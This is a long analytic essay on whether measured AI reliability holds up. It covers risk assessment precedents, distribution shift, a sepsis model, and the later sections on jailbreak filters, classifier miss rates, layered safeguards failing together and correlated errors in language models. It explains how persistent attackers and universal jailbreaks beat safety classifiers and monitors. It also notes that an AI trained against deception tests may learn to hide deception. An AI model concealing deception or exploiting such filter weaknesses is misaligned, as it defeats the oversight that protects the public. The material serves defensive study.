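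People have occasionally set such limits for themselves. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for MIRI, an institute that warns against building superhuman AI, recounts how the physicist Arthur Compton set one during the Manhattan Project. He decided to leave if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. On the medical rule, this limit would treat igniting the atmosphere as about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. Compton couldn't test his estimate on labelled cases, but his colleagues could calculate the chance from well-understood physical laws. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a language model's users will do with an answer.

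Calculations of very small risks also have to allow for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

total risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose an assessor calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The total risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The instructions that Hendrie sent to Congress contain a similar warning about placing high confidence in estimates far below what experience supports.

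The medical rule is still useful for catastrophes because it shows how cautious a component should be. But it works only if someone can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand. If nobody can, a developer who follows the rule strictly will stop the system almost every time. A developer who wants to avoid that needs protection that doesn't depend on the score, such as the containment building around a reactor.

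### Carrying risk assessment over to AI

Several groups now want to adapt the nuclear method to AI systems. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why it needs changing. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates, but a neural network can't easily be split into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways that aren't on any fault tree, for example by achieving its objective in a way its designers didn't foresee. They compare this to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

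The framework starts from aspects of the AI system, such as what it can do, what it knows and which tools it can use. Assessors trace how each aspect could lead to harm, and work backwards from potential harms to the conditions that would allow them. They place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data can't support precise figures. They record their assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

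The bands are a sensible response to the mistake Lewis and colleagues found in WASH-1400, which stated its results too precisely. But Wisakanto and colleagues want to produce "quantified absolute risk estimates", and the NRC's 1979 instructions barred such estimates for parts of a reactor unless the data were adequate, even if the analysis was deliberately pessimistic. Lewis and colleagues had been more lenient and would have allowed the method where the data could support only a bound. A broad band might meet their standard if its upper end is high enough, but it is hard to know how high it must be when the analysis may have missed the most important path to harm.

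*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. The paper recommends the same combination for AI, but acknowledges that the opacity of current systems makes strong guarantees difficult, and calls for research on systems whose safety people can verify. In one arrangement it describes, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

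They also criticise developers for treating tests of an AI's capabilities as if they measured risk. A test might show that a chatbot can explain how to grow a virus. To estimate the risk, an assessor also needs to know how many people would try to grow it, how much the answer would help them, and what else might stop them. These factors may depend on one another, so multiplying separate estimates can give the wrong result, as in the robbery case.

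Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) developed *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* from a workshop of 22 experts. They find no consensus on what good AI risk modelling looks like, even though the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for "state of the art" methods. They argue that the classical approach assumes engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. One proposal they discuss is the Bayesian network, which represents how the success of one stage of an attack depends on earlier stages, but experts have to supply many of the probabilities and find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. Wisakanto and two of Touzet's co-authors also helped write this paper, so the agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

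The MIRI essay is more sceptical, arguing that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. Engineers in older industries have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. The essay also distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. Unlike a valve, an AI can learn to pass inspections, so developers who train it to pass tests for deception may teach it to conceal deception, turning an evident failure into a hidden one.

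The essay still uses a risk matrix, a standard chart of likelihood against severity, and places human extinction on it with a probability of 5–10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The figure shows what the respondents believed, but there is no record of similar predictions from which to judge whether such beliefs are calibrated. The essay also complains that no major AI company has published a concrete estimate of the risk left after its safeguards. This complaint is easier to defend. Such an estimate would be uncertain, as WASH-1400's was, but outsiders could examine the assumptions behind it.

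### Conditions and disanalogies

The precedents have enough in common to suggest when people can reasonably rely on an uncertain number. Critics argue that learned components often fail to meet these conditions:

| Condition | Where it helped | How a learned component may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can list most ways to fail | Fault trees for reactors | No separate parts with known failure rates, and many possible inputs |
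| Designs stay similar for a long time | Airliners | Developers retrain or replace the component often |
| Use resembles the data behind the number | Radar-based encounters for ACAS X | New cameras, places, users or habits |
| Outcomes arrive quickly and often | Rain forecasts | Catastrophes are rare, and some misses stay hidden |
| The hazard doesn't adapt | Weather and worn pumps | Attackers study the component and look for its misses |
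| Other layers fail for different reasons | Defence in depth | Guards may share training data and blind spots, and every copy may make the same mistake |
| Someone can correct an error before it does great harm | Changing a patient's treatment | A crash or an attack may be irreversible |
| Independent critics can examine the number | The Lewis review and cross-examination in court | Developers may keep the component and its test data private |

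These differences affect some components more than others. An AI system that screens for eye disease has few if any attackers and can keep the same software for years. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons faces people who try to defeat it, and one miss could do enormous harm.

The precedents didn't meet all the conditions at first, either. Rasmussen's team used poor data to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened, and their method became more useful as engineers collected better data over the following decades. Supporters of PRA for AI can fairly ask for the same patience. But the pumps and valves in those reactors changed little while the data accumulated, and the regulator meanwhile didn't accept the calculation as a substitute for a containment building.

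## Whether measured reliability survives changed conditions

A pedestrian detector, unlike a reactor's pumps, may change several times a year as its developer retrains it, and the cars that use it move into new cities and weather. After each change, someone has to determine whether the earlier reliability measurements still apply.

### What a shift does to the bound and the score

A confidence bound applies only to the kinds of situation sampled in testing. Suppose a test supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for a pedestrian detector, but 1% of the pedestrians in real use are in situations the test never included. If the detector misses all of them, its overall miss rate could be as high as about 1.1%, eleven times the bound. More testing in the original situations would only tighten the bound on the roughly 0.1 percentage points that come from those situations.

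Confidence scores can fail on unfamiliar inputs because softmax, the function that produces them, divides all the probability among the categories in the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits has to label a letter as a digit, and may give that label a very high score. In a yes-or-no decision, a raw output of 2 becomes a score of 0.88, 4 becomes 0.98 and 8 becomes 0.9997. Raw outputs tend to grow as inputs get more extreme, so a pedestrian detector can give a strange shape a higher score than an ordinary pedestrian. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network gives almost any input a score close to 1 if the input's values are scaled up far enough. Real photographs have a limited range of brightness, so the proof explains how the problem arises without establishing how often it occurs in practice.

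In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network's confidence scores stay reliable when its inputs change. They trained networks on ordinary photographs, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, at five levels of severity each. They compared the plain softmax score with several methods meant to improve it, including temperature scaling and *ensembles* of ten separately trained networks.

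Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as image distortion increased. Temperature scaling kept the expected calibration error low on mildly distorted images, but the error rose significantly on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles performed best under heavy distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the gain didn't come from size alone. When the researchers showed networks trained on digits images of letters, most methods still produced confident answers.

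These networks are old and small by today's standards. In 2021 Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that newer image networks were better calibrated and lost less of their calibration under distribution shift, so the problem is smaller than it was in 2019.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients is a well-documented example of measured performance failing to carry over to new conditions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

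University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an outside test of Epic's sepsis model, published in 2021, on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

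The change of hospital may explain only part of this drop. Epic had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, arguing that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. But a different threshold couldn't raise the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

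Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A review of outside tests put the model's average score at 0.65, according to TechTarget. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Other developers' models have had similar problems. One neural network for intensive care scored 0.84 on test patients from an American database and 0.67 on patients in Berlin.

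In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
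| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so the results don't show how it would perform in a hospital that skipped this step. Wong and colleagues left out the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available.

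In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians. With the definition of sepsis used in training, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was probably higher because it included many patients who soon went home and were easy to rank as low risk. A hospital with a different mix of patients would therefore get a different overall figure from the same model. The figure also depends on how sepsis is defined. Under three established definitions, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

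Running the model silently also avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues faced. Doctors who receive alerts may order more cultures and antibiotics, which the standard definition of sepsis counts as signs of suspected infection. An alert can therefore lead to a patient being counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

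Local retraining evidently helped, but hospitals still can't use one another's reliability figures. Each hospital has to retrain the model, choose its own threshold and test the result on its own patients.

### Recombining miss rates when the mix changes

Testers can prepare for some shifts by measuring the miss rate separately in each situation. The pedestrian detector from the earlier example misses 0.1% of people in daylight and 2% at night. Suppose those rates come from this test:

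| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 18,000 | 18 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Night | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 2.6% |
| Together | 20,000 | 58 | 0.29% | 0.36% |

A tenth of the pedestrians the car encounters are out at night, as in the test, so 0.36% is a sound bound for current use. Then the operator extends its taxi service into the evening, and the night share rises to 40%. The expected miss rate becomes

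0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%

This is more than twice the old bound, although the detector hasn't changed. An assessor couldn't have predicted this increase from the bottom row alone. With separate rows, the assessor can also recombine the bounds, which gives 0.6 × 0.15% + 0.4 × 2.6%, or 1.13%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

The calculation needs no new driving, but it assumes that the 2% still applies to the new nights. If the earlier night-time pedestrians were on lit city streets and the new ones are on dark country roads, the testers need a separate row for dark country roads.

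*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) turns this idea into a method for updating the estimates. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a running count of successes and failures in each. The counts can come from *shadow mode*, in which the component runs in the vehicle without controlling it. If the probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

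In a test of the method on labelled driving images, a recent object detector found 65.3% of all the people in the images, 65.0% of those on clear days and 58.1% of those on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. Many of the people it missed may have been far away or mostly hidden, so these figures don't mean that a car would fail to brake for a third of the pedestrians in its path.

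The foggy result rests on only 22 people. CUBICS estimates the detection rate at 25%, because it starts each count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the 22 people were independent trials, a conventional 95% interval would run from about 8% to 45%. That interval is wide, but all of it is below the clear-day rate, which is a good reason to keep the car out of fog until someone has tested it further. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there.

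If the mix of situations stays the same, the recombined estimate equals the pooled estimate, 65.3%. Its stated uncertainty is about 21 times as large as the pooled estimate's, because it accounts for the limited evidence from rare situations and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation counts old results as much as new ones, so a detector that has got worse could keep a good record for a long time. They also acknowledge that wrong weather labels make the situations look more alike than they are, and that the calculation leaves out any situation nobody listed. The test images came with the right answers, but in shadow mode nobody learns about a pedestrian the detector missed unless another sensor or a person finds the miss.

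### Detecting a shift without the right answers

Since labels are often late or missing, some methods use only the inputs. SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures how far recent inputs differ from the training data. One measure it can use is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If 20% of the training images are darker than a certain level but 60% of the latest 500 images are, the gap at that level is 0.4, and the distance is the largest such gap at any level of brightness. With 500 independent images and a large training set, chance alone would produce a distance above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. The system can carry on if the distance is small, collect more data if it is moderate, and hand over to a person if it is large.

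This should work well for lasting changes, such as a dirty lens or a clinic's new camera, but much less well for a single strange case. One unfamiliar pedestrian in a window of 500 images barely changes the distribution, and at ten images a second the window takes 50 seconds to fill.

A shift detector can instead check each input separately for unfamiliarity, but it may misclassify some of them. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested programs trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image was. The programs rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the photographs they were trained on.

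Even a perfect shift detector wouldn't reveal whether the error rate had risen. A fleet that moves from a rainy city to a sunny one undergoes a large shift but may miss fewer pedestrians. Dey and colleagues prove a related limit on correcting a language model's confidence scores. Their method trains a separate program to predict which answers are right, then uses its predictions on new, unlabelled questions to correct the scores. The method sometimes can't distinguish two sets of questions, even though answers with the same score are right more often in one set than in the other. It then applies the same correction to both sets, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

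They therefore use labelled questions from the new population to decide whether to adopt a correction. In 43% of 47,400 replays of that decision, their test adopted a correction that lowered the error, compared with 15% for an older test. A developer with few labelled questions may therefore be unable to confirm that a useful correction works.

The fallback also has to work under the changed conditions. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) reports that the sudden, widespread failures appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote operators. Stopping may have been safer than continuing on a guess, but a developer that had staffed for the average number of requests for help would have had too few operators that day.

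### Conformal methods that adjust

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration cases to choose sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate, but it requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to relax this requirement by reweighting the calibration cases. If night-time cases make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of use, each night-time case gets a weight of 5 and each daytime case a weight of 5/9. The guarantee then applies to the new mix.

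Reweighting uses the data less efficiently. By a standard formula, 1,000 calibration cases with these weights are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. If the calibration data contain no night-time cases, reweighting cannot correct for their absence. The method also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. It would not have fixed the pneumonia network that rated asthmatic patients as low risk, because sending those patients home would have changed how likely they were to die.

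Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive method in 2021 that needs no such assumption. It adjusts the permitted error level α after every case:

new α = old α + step × (target error rate − error)

where "error" is 1 if the set of answers left out the true one and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, each error lowers α by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. Nineteen successes cancel out one error, so the long-run error rate approaches 5% however the data change.

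The method needs the true answer soon after each case. A weather forecaster has it the next day, but an eye clinic may wait years to learn that it cleared a sick patient. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. After a sudden change, errors can cluster until the method adjusts, and the caution that follows doesn't help the people already harmed.

### Updating the safety argument in operation

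Some engineers also want the safety case to change as evidence arrives. They monitor a claim with a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold that shows when the claim may be failing. *Lagging* indicators count harmful events, such as accidents, while *leading* indicators give earlier warnings, such as a rise in low-confidence classifications.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies this to its traffic cone detector in a driving simulator. The monitor examines ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises gradually with frames that have no violations and drops immediately after a violation. This method deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian updating to prioritize a prompt response to danger over statistical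 exactness. In one scene, confidence fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and then slowly recovered.

The result depends heavily on the violation threshold. A detector that missed two of every five cones in every frame would never trigger a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising even though its detection rate had fallen from about 96% to 60%. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, which they won't be if the same cone stays hidden from one group to the next. The simulator recorded where every cone was, but that information isn't available on a real road. An indicator based on low confidence scores doesn't need it, but can fail to give a warning when the detector is wrong and its confidence scores are high.

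### What to test again after an update

Retraining can change any of a component's answers, including those it used to get right. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians before retraining and 80 after. It is better on average, but 50 of the 80 may be people it detected before, perhaps mostly wheelchair users. Comparing only the totals would not reveal these new misses.

After retraining, developers therefore need to renew:

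- the miss rate and false alarm rate, with their bounds, in each important situation
- the calibration of the scores, including any temperature or conformal cut-off
- the operating threshold, since the same score may now mean something different
- the performance of the whole system, including any guard or doctor who handles the doubtful cases

When developers update a component, they can usually keep the list of hazards and the description of how people use the system, if neither has changed. They can also keep labelled test cases that were not used in training. But if they add the old version's failures to the training data, those cases are no longer a fair test. If they change only the threshold, they can recalculate error rates from stored scores, though they still need to check that the fallback can handle the new number of cases.

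Retesting after frequent updates requires many cases. Supporting a miss-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss, so a developer who released a new version every week and used fresh cases each time would need 156,000 a year. Reusing cases reduces this number, but developers may gradually adjust the component to them. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass. If 20 versions all had a miss rate exactly at the limit and each took an independent test with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%.

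### When monitoring comes too late

Monitoring works best when outcomes are frequent and arrive quickly. Dutta and colleagues studied hospitals that recorded about 240 sepsis cases a week, enough to detect a large drop in performance soon after it began. They found no drift in five and a half months.

An increase in rare accidents takes much longer to detect. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 encounters a day in which a miss would injure a pedestrian, and an update raises the detector's miss rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Injuries would rise from an average of one every 100 days to one every 10 days. The first injury after the update could easily be bad luck. Three injuries within 30 days would be convincing evidence that the miss rate had risen, since the old rate would produce that many only about 0.4% of the time, but three people would already have been hurt.

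A developer can reduce this harm by running the new version in shadow mode, releasing it to a few cars first and counting near misses. Near misses are more frequent than injuries, but they are a reliable warning only if the update hasn't changed how often near misses lead to injuries. A smaller release puts fewer people at risk each day but takes longer to reveal the problem.

Even one miss by a chatbot's weapons classifier may be too many, and if the missed request leads to an attack, the developer may learn of the miss only from the attack. Counting blocked requests wouldn't have revealed it, because a drop could mean either that fewer people were asking or that the classifier was missing more requests. The developer would have to keep measuring the miss rate with new test requests and have people check a sample of the traffic the classifier allowed.

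## Whether measured reliability survives adversaries and shared failures

A weapons classifier's average miss rate may be a poor guide to how it performs against someone trying to get past it. Unlike the fog and dirty lenses that make a pedestrian detector worse, that person searches for inputs the classifier misses and can reuse any they find.

### Why 99% may not be enough

A filter that blocks 99% of the attacks in a test could be either of two very different kinds. A *leaky* filter lets through a random 1% of attempts, whatever the technique. A filter *with a hole* always blocks 99 of the 100 techniques in the test and never blocks the remaining one.

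Both filters have a 1% miss rate against an attacker who picks a technique at random and tries it once. An attacker who keeps trying has a 50% chance of beating the leaky filter within 69 tries, and a 95% chance within 299. The filter with a hole will always stop an attacker who sticks to a technique it catches, but once they find one it misses, the miss rate is 100% for them and for anyone they tell.

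Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, has long called 99% a failing grade in security for this reason. His objection still allows for a tiny chance of failure. Someone could guess a random 128-bit encryption key, but they would need about 10³⁸ guesses for an even chance, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. Against a learned filter that blocks 99% of attacks, 69 tries may be enough for an even chance, and each blocked try can help the attacker work out roughly what the filter lets through.

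Developers can hide that information. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see, then decided in June 2026 to tell users whenever one of them fired. The company said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Hidden safeguards had let it release the model sooner and with few false alarms, but it called them the wrong trade-off because users should know when a safeguard affects them.

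### What an imperfect filter can still do

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that probably no AI model can be made fully robust to *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting past its safeguards. It says that classifiers make a successful jailbreak "very costly and high-effort", and that other layers of defense limit the damage when one succeeds.

Detection can make even a leaky filter much more useful. Suppose that each try gets through with probability m, and that each blocked try gets the attacker banned with probability d. The attacker continues until one of these happens, so

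chance of success before a ban = m / [m + (1 − m)d]

With m at 1% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%. Without bans, a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Being able to open ten accounts raises the chance from 9% to about 62%, so the protection depends heavily on keeping banned people out. The formula also doesn't apply to someone who already knows a technique that works, because they make no failed attempts to notice.

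A developer may still catch that person afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

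The 78% only approximates a detection rate because it is measured against another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. The same model also answers the user and then assesses the conversation, so an attacker who has misled it about a request may have misled it about the assessment too. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the company acknowledges the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to evade it. The system flags conversations for review and doesn't block anything itself.

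A miss rate per request doesn't measure misuse that is visible only across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes monitoring that Anthropic added for business customers because a series of requests can be harmful even if each one looks innocent.

Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines, but Anthropic was more suspicious because a military research institute would carry it out. This is good evidence that monitoring finds some worrying cases, but it can't show how many monitoring missed.

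### Which threats a 99% filter fits

A filter that stops 99% of scam messages prevents roughly 99% of the harm, as long as the scammers don't adapt. Each scam that gets through does limited damage, and banks and police can reverse some of it. The case for making misuse harder is strong here, and also when the people attempting it would give up after a few refusals.

The case for accepting measured reliability is much weaker where one successful attack could kill thousands of people. If defeating a filter takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, that will deter most individuals, but a government weapons programme can easily pay for it. The security engineers' objection is hard to answer when attackers have that much patience and money, unless other safeguards would still stop them.

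The breadth of a jailbreak also matters, because making a weapon takes more than one answer. If an attacker needs answers to eight dangerous questions and gets one independent try at each, the chance of getting all eight past the leaky filter is 1 in 10¹⁶. But if one technique works for all eight, the attacker only has to find that technique. This is why developers worry most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions.

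Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that reveals a software flaw scores high if no other tool can find that flaw, and zero if every scanner already detects it.

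The response to Fable 5 had already shown why people might disagree about severity. The US government imposed export controls on the model three days after its release in June 2026, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the company considered the jailbreak narrow, and Anthropic later said that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

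That 99% is for a technique the developer had already seen and trained the classifier to block, so it doesn't estimate how well the classifier would do against an unreported one.

### Published figures for one classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for the classifiers that block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, and it added 23.7% to computing costs. Participants in a public contest to break the classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

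The second *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, which Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Anthropic released in January 2026, compares four systems. Human testers competed to get past each one:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million tries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, which checks questions and answers separately | 13 in 695,000 tries | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
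| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal signals | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions and graders score each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The rates therefore measure how often testers discover a high-risk jailbreak, not the share of attacks the system misses. The paper's test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier contests comes closer to measuring that share. In that test, the part of the final system that needs the least compute, used alone, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed.

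The final system costs far less to run than the 2025 design, at about 1% of the cost of running the chatbot, according to Anthropic. Refusals fell by about a third, from the 0.073% of requests that the table gives for the 2025 design to 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 version added in its original test. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

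The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is also weaker than the rates make it seem. If it were no better than the 2025 design, testers would find about 3.7 jailbreaks on average in 198,000 tries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were no better than the intermediate systems, they would find one or none about half the time. These calculations treat the tries as independent, but a tester's tries usually build on one another, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic now recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, but the comparison of the four systems doesn't include any.

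The results also depend on who does the testing. None of the contest's testers found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the contest found some with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. In about 1,736 hours of testing the final system, testers found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one. With only one found, the 95% interval for the rate of finding high-risk jailbreaks runs from about one in 300 hours to about one in 70,000 hours.

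These figures come from the system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and don't apply to Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic launched with much broader filters. The refusal rate depends on how dangerous Anthropic thinks a mistake would be, so it has not simply fallen over the two years.

A miss rate also covers only the requests that reach the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors' conversations for 11 months. Contractors may be less likely than the public to seek weapons, but the miss rate on their traffic was 100%, and testing the classifiers would never have revealed that they were off.

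### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one filter. If two layers each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that both miss only 1 in 10,000. The correct formula is

chance that both miss = (miss rate of layer A) × (share of A's misses that B also misses)

If the layers fail independently, layer B misses 1% of what layer A missed, and the combined miss rate is 1 in 10,000. If B instead misses 30% of what A missed, the combined rate is 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times higher but still lower than the rate for one layer alone.

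This can happen even if the layers share no parts. Suppose that 1 in 30 dangerous requests is hard to recognise, and that each layer misses 30% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each layer then misses 1% of all dangerous requests. Even if chance alone decides which hard requests each layer misses, B will miss 30% of the requests that A misses, because all of those are hard. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the general mathematics of this effect for conventional software in 1985.

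An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing the hard requests. A hard request gets past both layers 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time, which is about 1 in 11 instead of the expected 1 in 10,000.

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write the same program. Three versions could run side by side, with a majority vote overruling an error in any one of them. Butler and Finelli calculated how often the vote would fail if each version failed once in a million inputs and received one input a second. The chance of a failed vote during an hour would be about 1 in 100 million if the versions failed independently, but about 1 in 280 if all three always failed on the same inputs.

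In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. Some critics disputed the experiment, but other researchers later confirmed the finding.

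Those programs were far less reliable than flight software, so the experiment can't show how often nearly perfect programs fail together. Testing can't easily show it either. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed that the programs fail independently would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300.

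### Language models share mistakes

There is even more reason to expect large language models to fail together, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

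Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Buying the two best models from rival developers may therefore provide less protection than their separate scores suggest.

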